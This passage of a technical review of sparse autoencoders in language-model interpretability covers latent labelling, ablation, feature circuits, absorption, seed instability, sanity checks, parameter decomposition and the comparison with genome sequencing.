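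If the labelling model sees only a latent's strongest activations, it tends to write a precise label that fails on the weaker ones, but if it sees examples from the whole range, it may write a label too vague to be useful.

Random texts also make the test too easy. Few of them contain a dollar sign, so the label "dollar signs" would score almost as well as the correct label for latent 52. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing labels on near misses and on texts that activate similar latents, since one description can fit several unrelated latents. EleutherAI tried a harder test, asking a language model to write new texts from the label alone. For a significant fraction of labels, these texts didn't activate the latent.

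More recent work brings automated labelling closer to what Riggs did by hand. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposes competing labels and writes prompts to decide between them. On Gemma 2 models, its labels were better than those written in a single attempt. Free-text labels can also be vague, and similar latents can get differently worded labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language for describing patterns. The resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent.

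### Labels from the output side

Some latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them alone. EleutherAI found one that was active on seemingly random prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Its effect on the model's output explained the pattern, because it made words such as "she", "her" and "herself" more likely to come next.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label latents by their effect on the model's output. The method that needs the least compute multiplies a latent's writing direction by the unembedding, the table of weights that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. This gives a list of the tokens that the latent promotes most directly. A second method amplifies the latent on a few texts and records which tokens' scores change.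 A language model then writes a description from either list.

In one of their examples, a latent is active in text about business and competition, and it promotes words to do with war. Together, these two observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

To test whether a label describes a latent's effect, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had the model generate text while they amplified that latent, then did the same for each of two random latents. They asked a language model to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Labels based on the tokens a latent promotes did better on this test than labels based on the text that activates it, but worse at predicting which inputs activate it. Combining the two methods generally worked best, and for Gemma 2 it improved both scores by 6 to 10 per cent over the best single method. The promoted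 tokens also helped the researchers write inputs that activated some latents previously thought dead.

Output-side labels fail for other latents, including the one for LaTeX. Riggs found nothing meaningful in the tokens it promoted. This may be because the latent sits early in the model, so later layers process its contribution before it affects the output. *Query Lens*, a 2026 conference paper, addresses this by following a latent's effects through later layers as well as directly to the output. It also identifies the tokens that switch the latent on. With this method, a latent whose promoted tokens had looked like random symbols turned out to concern food.

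In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study latents using only the weights, without example texts or a labelling model. They compare a latent's reading direction with the model's initial token vectors, as in the Polish-surname example, and its writing direction with the unembedding. They also calculate how the writing direction would affect attention in the next layer. This can show that a latent helps move information even if it isn't tied to any particular word.

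By Liu and Deng's criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens. The share depends on the cutoffs they chose, but the pattern across layers changed little when they tried different ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents in early layers mostly detected input tokens and those in late layers mostly predicted output tokens. They then ablated some of the latents that met the criteria. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this changed the expected token's score more than ablating a latent of similar strength that did not meet them.

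### Editing a latent without adding other damage

Ablation requires a decision about the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If e is this reconstruction error, then

h = b + Dz + e

If a researcher changes the code from z to z′ and puts the decoded result, b + Dz′, back into the model, the edit changes the chosen latent but also deletes the reconstruction error e. Losing e can make the model's predictions much worse by itself. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations after one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, without editing any latent, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. So if predictions get worse after a researcher ablates a latent this way, the cause could be either the ablation or the missing error.

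The solution is to keep the error and add only the change:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

If z′ equals z, this gives back h exactly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was 2·d2, but shrinkage reduced the latent to 1.8, so e is 0.2·d2. Putting the reconstruction into the model would reduce the activation to 1.8·d2 even without an edit, while the error-preserving formula leaves it at 2·d2. If we then ablate the latent, 0.2·d2 remains. The formula therefore isolates the effect of the *latent*, but part of the *feature* may remain in the error.

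Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of edit to test which latents matter for a simple task. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a second sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied the values of selected latents from that run into the run on the first sentence, a technique called activation patching. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the second sentence.

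Even an error-preserving edit can produce an activation that the model would never produce on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edit with a random one of the same size, and setting the latent to values it takes on real text.

### From latents to circuits

Ablation can also show how latents depend on one another. Cunningham and colleagues started with a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M that promotes closing parentheses. They collected 20 texts in which its activation was at least half its maximum, then reran the model on each, ablating the previous layer's latents one at a time. The latents whose removal weakened the parenthesis latent most were its main causes. Repeating this for each cause gives a tree of causes that runs back through the model's layers. The earlier latents in this tree responded to contexts where a parenthesis is likely to close, such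 as dates and acronyms.

Such a tree is a small circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Ablating every latent separately soon takes too much compute. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) searched almost 600,000 candidates for the causes of a single latent in the same small model. It used a linear approximation, which estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient calculation.

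Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the method and applied it to grammar. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" the reverse. Let m be the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs. The approximate effect of replacing a latent's value a with its value a* in the other sentence is

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a* − a)

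The circuit contains the latents with the largest effects and the strongest connections between them. It also includes the reconstruction errors, so any part of the behaviour the dictionary misses appears as an unexplained contribution.

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues fixed every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Circuits with fewer than 100 parts preserved most of that preference, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of those parts are error terms, and each error term is a whole vector that can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the error terms in the residual stream.

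One circuit, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does", has 86 parts. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause about the managers begins and ends, which helps carry the information that "athlete" is singular forward to the verb. This is a plausible account of how the model avoids matching the verb to "managers", but the circuit preserved only 21 per cent of the behaviour.

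Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, in which gender did not predict profession, it identified the profession correctly 61.9 per cent of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time. A person then read through the latents in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, while the match with gender fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. This required no balanced training data.

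### When a successful edit misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change a model's answer exactly as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the answer.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three internal units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

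The third unit contains x and normally determines the output by itself. The first also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero without patching. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds 1. The patch changed the output by using the difference between the two inputs in the first unit to change the second, which can make it appear to have found where the network stores the input it uses.

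The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on a task like the one with Alice and Bob. Makelov and colleagues searched one MLP for a direction that, when patched, would make the model favour the wrong name. The best direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name. But patching the entire MLP, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. Part of the direction lay in dimensions that have no effect on the MLP's output. When the researchers removed this part, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. When they ran the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model favoured the wrong name.

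Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate the toy network's three internal dimensions so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, without changing the function the network computes, but they reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a model's division into components determines which of its pathways are real.

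Ablation can also understate a latent's role. If a model has two pathways for the same job, removing a latent from one of them may change nothing, even though the model normally uses that latent.

Sparse autoencoders may be less prone to the patching illusion, because ordinary training doesn't search for directions that change the output. The illusion is still possible, since a latent could combine a signal the model ignores with a direction it rarely uses, and editing this latent would still produce the expected behaviour. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but it wouldn't show how the model produces the behaviour without the edit.

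## Whether the latents are the model's own units

A latent can have an accurate label and a predictable effect without being one of the units the model computes with. Much of the hope for sparse autoencoders rests on the stronger idea that a model has a definite list of features, which a good enough dictionary will recover. Two predictions of this idea hold up poorly: that widening the dictionary adds features without changing the existing ones, and that a second training run produces the same list as the first.

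### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a larger dictionary often splits a latent into narrower ones. For example, where a small dictionary has a latent for mathematics, a larger one may have latents for algebra and geometry.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the effect using the first letter of a word, a property with a known right answer. In one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries they found two latents for the letter L, one active on tokens beginning with a lower-case *l* and the other on tokens beginning with a capital. To detect such cases automatically, they trained probes that could use only a few latents and checked whether allowing one more made a clear difference. A second latent helped a good deal for L but not for N.

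Splitting does little harm by itself. Both L latents are easy to recognise, and whether one latent or two is better depends on the purpose. But splitting has no natural stopping point before the lookup table that Gao and colleagues warned about, which has one latent for every activation. Latents can also be divided into broader concepts. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". What counts as one feature therefore depends partly on how many latents researchers choose.

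### Absorption

Absorption is more troublesome, because the latent still looks right. In a dictionary for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It activates on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and an ordinary probe detects the initial S. Latent 1085 activates on "short" and its variants instead.

Chanin and colleagues found the missing S information in latent 1085. They compared each latent's writing direction with the probe's direction for S using cosine similarity, the inner product of two directions after both are scaled to length 1. Latent 1085 scored 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's score. But on "short" it was about five times as strong as latent 6510 usually is, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.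 After they removed the S component from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement whenever one feature implies another, as in the earlier example of commas and punctuation. Suppose that "starts with S" is present in 25 per cent of inputs and "short" in 5 per cent, always together with the first. Let their directions, s and t, be perpendicular, and let each feature have strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each has an average penalty of

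0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

In the absorbing dictionary, the S latent switches off whenever "short" is present, and the "short" latent writes both directions at once. As with the comma latent, this costs about 1.41 instead of 2, so the average penalty is

0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so training favors the second, which is sparser. Even the simplest encoder can implement it. If the S latent's encoder direction is s − t, its inner product with the input is 1 when only S is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when the word is "short". Penalizing the number of active latents instead of their total strength doesn't prevent this, since the average number also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies and got the absorbing solution. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered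 all of them.

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to another token.

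The danger for safety work is that a latent is labelled "deception" because it responds to most examples of deception, but does not activate on one particular kind. The Matryoshka design greatly reduces absorption, as the figures in the section on training showed. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of features directly and uses the same first-letter tests. Both approaches are based on the view that a flat list of latents fits nested concepts badly.

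### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing that made the matched directions most similar overall. They counted a latent as shared if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other dictionary.

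For an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the latents were shared between runs with about 32,000 latents per dictionary, compared with 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B with 131,000. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on the detection test. The closest latent in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second dictionary would presumably have missed the country-name latent.

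Longer training increased the overlap, but wider dictionaries reduced it, so scale alone may not solve the problem. The older ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

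Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) support part of the stronger idea in their June reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar writing direction. On average, about 75 per cent did. This test was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's and used a smaller dictionary, so the two results don't conflict. Many latents came back in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

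The latents that reappeared contributed more to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of these stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for how rarely those are active. Removing the unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on both. The unstable latents' labels also tended to describe surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable latents.

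The unstable latents weren't simply noise either, because together their directions occupied a limited region of the activation space that was largely the same in every run. Two runs can produce different latents that span the same region, just as any two arrows in a plane that aren't parallel can be combined to make every other arrow in it. If this explanation is right, the latents are reproducible as a group but not individually. This is a real defence of the method, but a limited one, because researchers label individual latents.

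### Controls with nothing to find

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a good test of interpretability should give it a poor score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. They labelled a sample of latents automatically and scored the labels with the fuzzing test. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer.

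A further control by Heap and colleagues suggests why. When they gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. Without this change, a randomly initialised network gives the word *boat* the same initial vector every time, and much of the text's structure survives through the layers. A latent for *boat* can therefore be labelled easily and correctly, even though it reflects nothing the network has learned.

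In later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. So the autoencoders apparently pick up something the models learned in training that the usual score does not measure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one baseline they froze the writing directions at their random starting values and trained everything else. In another they froze the reading directions. In a third, the soft-frozen baseline, they let each writing direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

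Overall, the baselines came remarkably close to fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automated labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These numbers are less damning than they look, because the closest matches came mostly from the soft-frozen baseline, which isn't very random. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly every feature, so a soft-frozen latent can still turn substantially towards a feature. When the writing directions were completely frozen, variance explained dropped to 0.58 and the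 score for changing facts dropped to about 0.6.

The concept-detection result is harder to dismiss. In one comparison, an autoencoder with completely frozen writing directions matched the fully trained one, with both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method itself.

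On the other side, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with the base model's own neurons on Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1. The latents separated concepts more cleanly, and partially suppressing them gave more precise control over a concept. This supports the original case for autoencoders, that latents are less polysemantic than neurons, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement a randomised autoencoder would also deliver.

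### Recovery when the answer is known

With artificial data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the directions that generated the activations. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance and recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly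 all of them among the most common.

The advantage of TopK depends on setting k correctly. As noted earlier, its recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when k was set wrongly. The same experiment included a rival method that assigns latents to different activation frequencies. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this method recovered everything when those frequencies covered the real ones, but only 3.9 per cent when they didn't.

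It is hard to say how far the artificial results carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues consider their set-up easier than reality because the features are independent, but interference between the features also makes it harder. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of roughly 0.45 to a reading that should be 1 or 0. A model that has to read its own features probably wouldn't pack them so tightly. Despite this objection, the finding that variance explained is a very poor indicator of feature recovery still holds.

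### What the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary might be incomplete even if all its latents were genuine. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every borough of London and name streets in many of them. But as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) point out in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, Templeton and colleagues found that only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a latent in their dictionary of 34 million. A latent for a rarely mentioned borough reduces the average loss by very little, so training is unlikely to produce one.

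O'Neill and colleagues propose training sparse autoencoders on a single domain. They used about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared the results with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. Their dictionaries explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance and contained latents for conditions such as infectious mononucleosis. Some of the gain is unsurprising, since the general dictionaries also had to cover everything else. The approach also requires knowing in advance which domain matters, which someone looking for a hidden goal may not know.

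Rare features don't seem to account for everything that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied reconstruction errors in Gemma 2 9B. As dictionaries got wider, the error shrank towards a level above zero, as Gao and colleagues had found for other models. A linear function of the activation could predict a large part of the error, which suggests that this part came from ordinary features the dictionary had not yet learned. The rest was harder for additional autoencoders to learn and probably contained fewer such features, but it still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

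Some of the difficulty may come from features that aren't single directions, such as the circle of weekdays. Suppose the circle has radius 1. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every point exactly, and the sum of their strengths averages 1.27. With 24 latents spaced 15 degrees apart, every point is close to some latent's direction, and the smallest sum that reconstructs it exactly is about 1.01. The twenty extra latents don't improve accuracy, but they can cut the sparsity penalty on that sum by a fifth whenever the feature is present.

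*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that autoencoders gain slightly by "tiling" a circle in this way, and warns that they may miss rarer features as a result. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a circle or a curved surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tiling from the other solution, in which a small group of latents together covers the whole shape. In both cases, no single latent is the feature. A tile labelled "Tuesday" omits that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and a latent from a group may have no sensible label at all. Since many different groups can cover the same shape, curved features would also help explain why dictionaries vary with the seed.

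### Whether a dictionary shortens the account

In 2024 Lee Sharkey, who had tried sparse autoencoders on superposition two years earlier, published a research agenda built around them. He argued that a good description of a network should be both accurate and short. A list of all the weights would be accurate but far too long. He thought the reconstruction term makes an autoencoder's description accurate, and the sparsity penalty makes it short because fewer latents are active on each input. Two other alignment researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Erik Jenner, disputed the claim about length.

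Greenblatt thought that a full explanation of a network couldn't be much smaller than the network. A 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or roughly ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might reduce that a hundredfold, which still leaves 100,000 books. He also bet that mild changes to sparse autoencoders would not yield succinct, understandable explanations that recover more than 75 per cent of the training compute of a model's components. Sharkey answered that AI systems could do most of the reading, and that many uses need only a fraction of the explanation. An audit for deception might require explaining 0.0001 per cent of the network, but the auditor would have to identify the relevant part, which absorption makes harder.

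Jenner's more basic objection was that an autoencoder has fewer active parts per input but more parts in total and a higher loss. If only the number of active parts matters, the best description is a useless lookup table. If a higher loss is acceptable, training a smaller model could also shorten the description.

The arithmetic supports Jenner on total size. Each latent in the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has two vectors of 2,304 numbers, and one dictionary contains about 340 million numbers. A dictionary for each of the model's 26 layers would bring the total to 8.8 billion, over three times the model's parameter count.

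Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network together with everything it does on a dataset, not just the network. A lookup table is then a poor description because it grows with every new input, whereas reusable parts can describe a new input as a new combination of old ones. This also answers the point about smaller models, since a smaller network that performed equally well would have as much behaviour to describe. Jenner thought the argument depended on what counts as a "part", as "active" and as compression, and doubted that anyone had a clear intuition about these, let alone a definition. Sharkey acknowledged that he had no formal definition.

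The reply explains why sparsity could be useful in a dictionary larger than the model. But it holds only if the network reuses the parts, and a sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't measure whether the network does.

### Decomposing the weights

Sharkey's group has since moved from activations to parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a small language model into simple pieces that add up approximately to the original:

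W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u, much as a latent does. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. A separate network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the piece stays fully on. If g is 0, it may be on, off or anywhere between, and the model's output should hardly change. Training tries random values of r and also searches for the values that do the most damage. At the same time, it rewards using as few important pieces as possible.

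This requirement discourages splitting. If the method replaced one general piece with a hundred specialised copies and marked only one as important on each input, the other ninety-nine would sometimes be on as well, and the output would be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available pieces eightfold. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live latents in comparable transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

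The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. Its main decomposition has about 10,000 live pieces, and an average of 205 are important at each token. The method also handles attention layers, where autoencoders and transcoders have struggled. For example, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is" across several attention heads.

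The decomposition is still far from a complete account of the model. With every piece switched on, the model performs as well as the original did after 82 per cent of its training. This figure falls to 27 per cent with random values of r, and to between 8 and 12 per cent with only the important pieces switched on. The last range is comparable to the 10 per cent for the GPT-4 autoencoder, although that autoencoder replaced one layer and the decomposition replaces the whole model. No description that uses only a few parts at a time is yet close to Greenblatt's threshold of 75 per cent.

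The central requirement also has a problem. A short search for damaging values of r changes the output moderately, but one sixteen times as long changes it drastically, even though it changes only supposedly unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to such searches is necessary, and some failures may be harmless interference. They also concede that a short list of important parameters is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that they have no principled measure of a piece's simplicity. This is close to Jenner's complaint. Even so, the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about.

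### Going back to neurons

The model's own neurons are a second rival to latents, and using them requires no extra training. In the grammar experiments of Marks and colleagues, circuits of latents were far smaller than circuits of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons used the wrong numbers for the neurons, because they took the coordinates of an MLP's output, after a final table of weights has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this mixing, which made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller on the same grammar tasks with Llama 3.1 8B.

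They also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. They replaced the nonlinear steps with linear approximations when calculating gradients, but tested the resulting circuits on the original model. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, so the circuits were about as sparse as those built from autoencoder latents. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

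Neurons are part of the model, so using them as units introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on the seed of a second network. But a neuron in a small circuit for one task isn't necessarily monosemantic. It can help choose between "is" and "are" and still respond to unrelated things in other text. Finding the neurons that matter for a known behaviour is therefore easier than interpreting a neuron's activity. The residual stream, where researchers train many of their autoencoders, has no neurons to use as units.

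## The comparison with genome sequencing

Sequencing a genome gives biologists a list of its parts before they know what most of them do. The list makes many later questions easier to answer. For example, researchers can find which genes are altered in a tumour by comparing its DNA with the list, instead of hunting for each gene separately. Some researchers hope that a dictionary of latents will be as useful for studying neural networks.

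In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024), a former computational biologist, released 12 dictionaries of about 25,000 latents each. He called sparse autoencoders a major scientific breakthrough, apparently analogous to DNA or mRNA sequencing, and suggested that a detailed understanding of a model's internals could help with eliciting latent knowledge, mechanistic anomaly detection and retargeting the search. Bloom acknowledged that knowing a genome doesn't let anyone cure every disease, but he thought that some treatments, such as immune therapies for cancer, could not have been developed without such insight into cells. Some forms of AI misalignment might likewise be solvable only by people who can see inside the model.

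### How the terms match

| Genomics | Language models |
|---|---|
| Read the DNA sequence | Train a dictionary on activations |
| Annotate the genes | Label the latents |
| Knock out a gene and watch the cell | Ablate a latent and watch the output |
| Trace a pathway of interacting genes and proteins | Trace a circuit |
| Measure which genes are active in a sample | Record which latents are active on a text |

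The first row is the weakest match. A model's weights are arguably its closest equivalent to a DNA sequence, and developers have always had those. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from activations, which vary with the text. This makes activations more like mRNA, the working copies that a cell makes of the genes it is using. Training a dictionary therefore resembles working out a list of genes from mRNA alone. Such a list will omit any gene that is inactive in every sample. Similarly, a dictionary may omit features that rarely appear in the training text, as Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary omitted features for many London boroughs.

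### Data first, questions later

In his 2024 research agenda, Sharkey made a broader case for working this way. In hypothesis-driven science, researchers state a hypothesis and then collect data to test it. In what Sharkey calls Big Data-driven science, they first collect a large dataset, then look for structure in it that suggests hypotheses to test. He argued that this has worked well in genetics and in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, because their subjects are too complicated to understand by intuition.

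Sharkey's example of the hypothesis-driven approach was a well-known study of how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The researchers chose the task, wrote a dataset for it and looked for the attention heads that perform it. Sharkey considered the work solid, but thought it started from a human view of what the network does instead of from the network's own parts. He also pointed out that networks suit the data-first approach unusually well because researchers can easily collect causal data on them, which is hard in most sciences.

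A catalogue could be useful for alignment because it might contain something nobody thought to look for. A probe can only detect a property that someone has already labelled. Bloom hoped that sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, would still work if people are wrong about how models represent the world.

A catalogue also has to be easy to consult. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, from March 2024, introduced a public website for this purpose and compared it with the shared databases of modern biology. The site already had pages for more than 600,000 latents, where visitors could see what activates a latent and test it on their own text. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site now also covers 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and offers steering tools. Visitors can therefore repeat some of Riggs's checks on his LaTeX latent without writing code.

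In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the investor Roelof Botha compared the work of the interpretability company Goodfire to the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003. He described reading DNA as the first step and editing it as a later one. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, accepted the comparison and said his company thinks about it a lot. He predicted that researchers would fully understand neural networks in 2028, though perhaps in terms of units other than features and circuits.

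### Borrowing a test from genetics

Interpretability researchers have borrowed at least one method directly from biology, gene set enrichment analysis. Biologists comparing diseased tissue with healthy tissue can rank thousands of genes by how much their activity differs. The method tests whether the genes in a known set cluster near one end of the ranking. If genes for insulin signalling cluster near the bottom in patients with type 2 diabetes, for example, insulin signalling may be involved in the disease.

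*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) replaced the genes with tokens. For each latent, it ranked the vocabulary by the latent's direct effect on each token, from most promoted to most suppressed. The test goes down this ranking, keeping a running sum that rises at each token in the chosen set and falls at every other token. In the simplest version, each rise is 1 divided by the number of tokens in the set, and each fall is 1 divided by the number outside it. The enrichment score is the furthest the sum gets from zero.

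Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, three of them verbs ending in *-ing*. Going down a latent's ranking of the tokens, each verb adds 1/3 to a running sum and every other token subtracts 1/7. If one latent ranks the verbs first, second and fourth, the sum goes 0.33, 0.67, 0.52, 0.86 and then falls back to zero. The score is the sum's furthest point from zero, 0.86. If a second latent ranks the verbs second, fifth and ninth, the sum never gets further from zero than 0.24, so only the first latent promotes these verbs as a group.

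Bloom and Lin ran the test on 5,000 latents from one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their token sets came from spelling rules, an automatic part-of-speech tagger and lists of common first names. Latent 5382, for verbs ending in *-ing*, had the highest score among the verb sets. A few tokens in the set, including "Viking", "Ring" and "String", ranked surprisingly low because the tagger had mistaken them for verbs. The latent was therefore more accurate than the set used to test it.

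The test can also correct an impression formed from a latent's top few tokens. Latent 89's top tokens were each a space followed by two capital letters, but the latent turned out to promote tokens in capital letters more generally.

A high score can also be misleading. Latent 2896 scored well on boys' names and poorly on girls' names, but it also promotes titles such as "Mr", suppresses words associated with women and is often active on punctuation after "he" or "his". It is clearly related to gender, but "boys' names" is the wrong label.

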